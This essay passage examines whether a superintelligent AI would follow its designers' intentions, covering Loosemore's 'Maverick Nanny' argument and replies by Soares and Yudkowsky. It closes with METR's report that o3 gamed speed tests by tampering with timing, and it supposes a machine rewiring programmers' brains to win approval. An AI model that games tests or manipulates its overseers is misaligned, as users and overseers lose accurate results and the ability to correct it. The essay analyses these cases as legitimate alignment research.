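The designer can also make the mistake. She might want people to be happy, notice that happy people smile, and give the AI the supergoal of producing as many smiles as possible. The AI then covers the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Similarly, a mathematician might make solving the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's only supergoal. She valued the proof because someone could read it, and she didn't want it badly enough to kill anyone. Yudkowsky points out that none of this context reaches the AI. He thinks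 designers are tempted to set supergoals this way because a goal that depends on context looks like a loophole, and a fixed one seems easier to control.

| What goes wrong | By the agent's own goals | By the designer's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't foresee that a subgoal will damage its supergoal | It fails | It fails |
| A habit outlasts the reason for it | It fails | It fails |
| A fault replaces the supergoal with a subgoal | It fails at the time of the change, but not afterwards | It fails |
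| The designer installs her own subgoal as the agent's supergoal | It succeeds | It fails |

In the last case, the designer has made an error and the agent has not. If she tells the agent that its smiling faces don't make anyone happy, she is telling it something true about her source goal. The agent is then in the same position as Nadia when she reads about natural selection, not Ana when she sees her scans.

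### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that stories about a very intelligent machine in this position are incoherent. Gary Marcus, for example, wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. Others have imagined a machine that would rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars.

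He imagines the programmers talking to the machine, which he calls the Maverick Nanny. They remind it that its reasoning can lead to conclusions that conflict violently with the evidence. They tell it that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and that the dopamine plan is a perfect example. The Nanny would have to answer "I don't care" for the story to continue.

He thinks the Nanny could only answer this way if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The Nanny may be unsure about many things, but once its reasoning has produced a plan, it can't consider that the reasoning might be wrong.

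But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning often goes astray. It would know that abstract words such as "happiness" have no clear boundaries, that its probabilities and current beliefs could be wrong, that updates to its reasoning system can have unexpected effects, and that it often has to stop a search before finishing. So it would accept that its conclusions are fallible while acting as if they weren't. Loosemore thinks that no machine with such a central contradiction could be clever enough to overpower humanity.

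He even predicts that once the machine noticed the contradiction, it would redesign itself so that no single goal statement could lead it so far wrong. It would then look for the plan that best fitted many weak constraints. He thinks human minds work this way, and he points out that there are seven billion of them but no generally intelligent machine that relies on a single goal statement.

### The machine that understands and doesn't care

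His critics answer that the Nanny needn't think it is infallible. It can believe everything the programmers tell it, including that they hate the plan, wrote down the wrong goal, and would change that goal if they could. But its goal is to raise people's dopamine levels, and none of this shows that a drip would fail to raise them, so the Nanny would have no mistake to correct.

Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as its designers programmed it, which may not be how they intended it to act. The paper also uses the contraception case. People can understand perfectly well what natural selection "intended" sexual desire for and still not think contraception abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand what its designers intended and be unmoved, so they have to build it to pursue what they intended as well as make it intelligent.

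This comparison is a problem for Loosemore because humans are his own example of minds that balance many weak constraints. Nadia has such a mind, and she has no inclination to repair herself to fit the purpose that shaped her.

Loosemore has answered that his doctrine describes how the machine acts, whatever it says it believes. He imagines a superintelligent gardener with the goal of picking strawberries for the kitchen. Its planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener knows that fire will destroy the strawberries, and the people in the kitchen are shouting at it to stop, but it carries out the plan anyway. It therefore treats its planning system as always right, even though it can see that the system has made a mistake. Loosemore argues that a machine that planned this way would also bungle everything else it tried, and would never learn enough about the world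 to be dangerous.

He is right about the gardener. Its goal is to get strawberries, but it gets charcoal, so it fails by its own standard. This is the short-sighted kind of subgoal stomp, and we should expect an intelligent agent to stop when someone points it out. The Nanny is different because its goal, as its critics describe it, is high dopamine levels, and its plan produces them. The plan is dreadful for everyone else, but no information about strawberries, programmers or the Nanny itself would show that it doesn't work.

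### Whether the designer's intention is part of the goal

The two sides disagree about what the Nanny's goal is. Suppose the Nanny has to choose between putting people on a dopamine drip and helping them in ordinary ways. If only dopamine matters, the drip is worth 10 and ordinary help 3. If the goal is the happiness the programmers had in mind, the drip is worth −100 and ordinary help 5.

A machine whose goal is simply dopamine will choose the drip, because 10 is more than 3. The programmers' protest changes neither number.

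Now suppose that the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, and that it gives probability *q* to their having meant dopamine. The expected values are:

$$\text{Drip:}\ 10q - 100(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{Ordinary help:}\ 3q + 5(1-q)$$

The drip is better only if *q* is above about 0.94. If the machine starts with *q* at 0.95, the drip is worth 4.5 and ordinary help 3.1, so it prepares the drip. Then the programmers protest, and *q* falls to 0.01. The drip is now worth −98.9 and ordinary help 4.98. Like Ana's scans, the protest shows this machine that its plan defeats its own goal. If it said "I don't care" and carried on, it would be as incoherent as Loosemore claims.

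So Loosemore's argument works if and only if the designer's intention is part of the agent's goal. Each side tends to take its own answer for granted. Loosemore's critics picture a machine with a separate component that holds a fixed goal while the rest of the machine learns about the world. Loosemore pictures a machine that uses the same rich concepts for thinking and for choosing. If the Nanny's goal involves the concept of happiness it has learned from people, then their screams are evidence that its plan isn't making them happy. If the goal component only measures dopamine, the Nanny can understand happiness very well without using that understanding to make choices. We can't tell which kind of machine the designers have built just from knowing that it is superintelligent.

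Designers could try to include their intentions by adding what Loosemore calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky has warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to ask before it acts would rewire them without asking first. The question is fair if the machine counts rewiring someone as an act that needs permission, but the designers have to make sure that it does, and that it doesn't slant its questions to get approval. This brings back the original problem, because the designers have to say what they mean by "permission".

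The prediction that a machine will repair itself depends on the same point. A machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant has a strong reason to fix any part of itself that prevents this. A machine whose only goal is dopamine has no such reason, because it would get less dopamine after the repair, unless very intelligent agents tend to revise their final goals.

The designers' intentions also aren't automatically worth following. Dale and Saad think it's far from obvious that AI systems should follow human preferences, and mention that some people are sociopaths or sadists. If a sadist had built the Nanny to hurt people, and it had come to want something kinder, we would be glad that his intention wasn't part of its goal.

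### Evidence from language models

Language models give some evidence about whether an AI system that recognises what people want will act on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes got high scores by cheating. When its task was to make a program run faster, for example, it tampered with the timing so that the program only appeared fast. The researchers then asked it ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This counts against the idea that a system able to recognise such a conflict will always avoid it. But o3 may not have considered the question while it was working. Its answers also don't show whether training had given it the goal of scoring well, in which case it succeeded by its own standard, or the goal of helping the user, which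 it failed to act on. It may have had no stable goal of either kind. And o3 was far less capable than the superintelligent machine in Loosemore's argument, so his prediction about such a machine remains untested.
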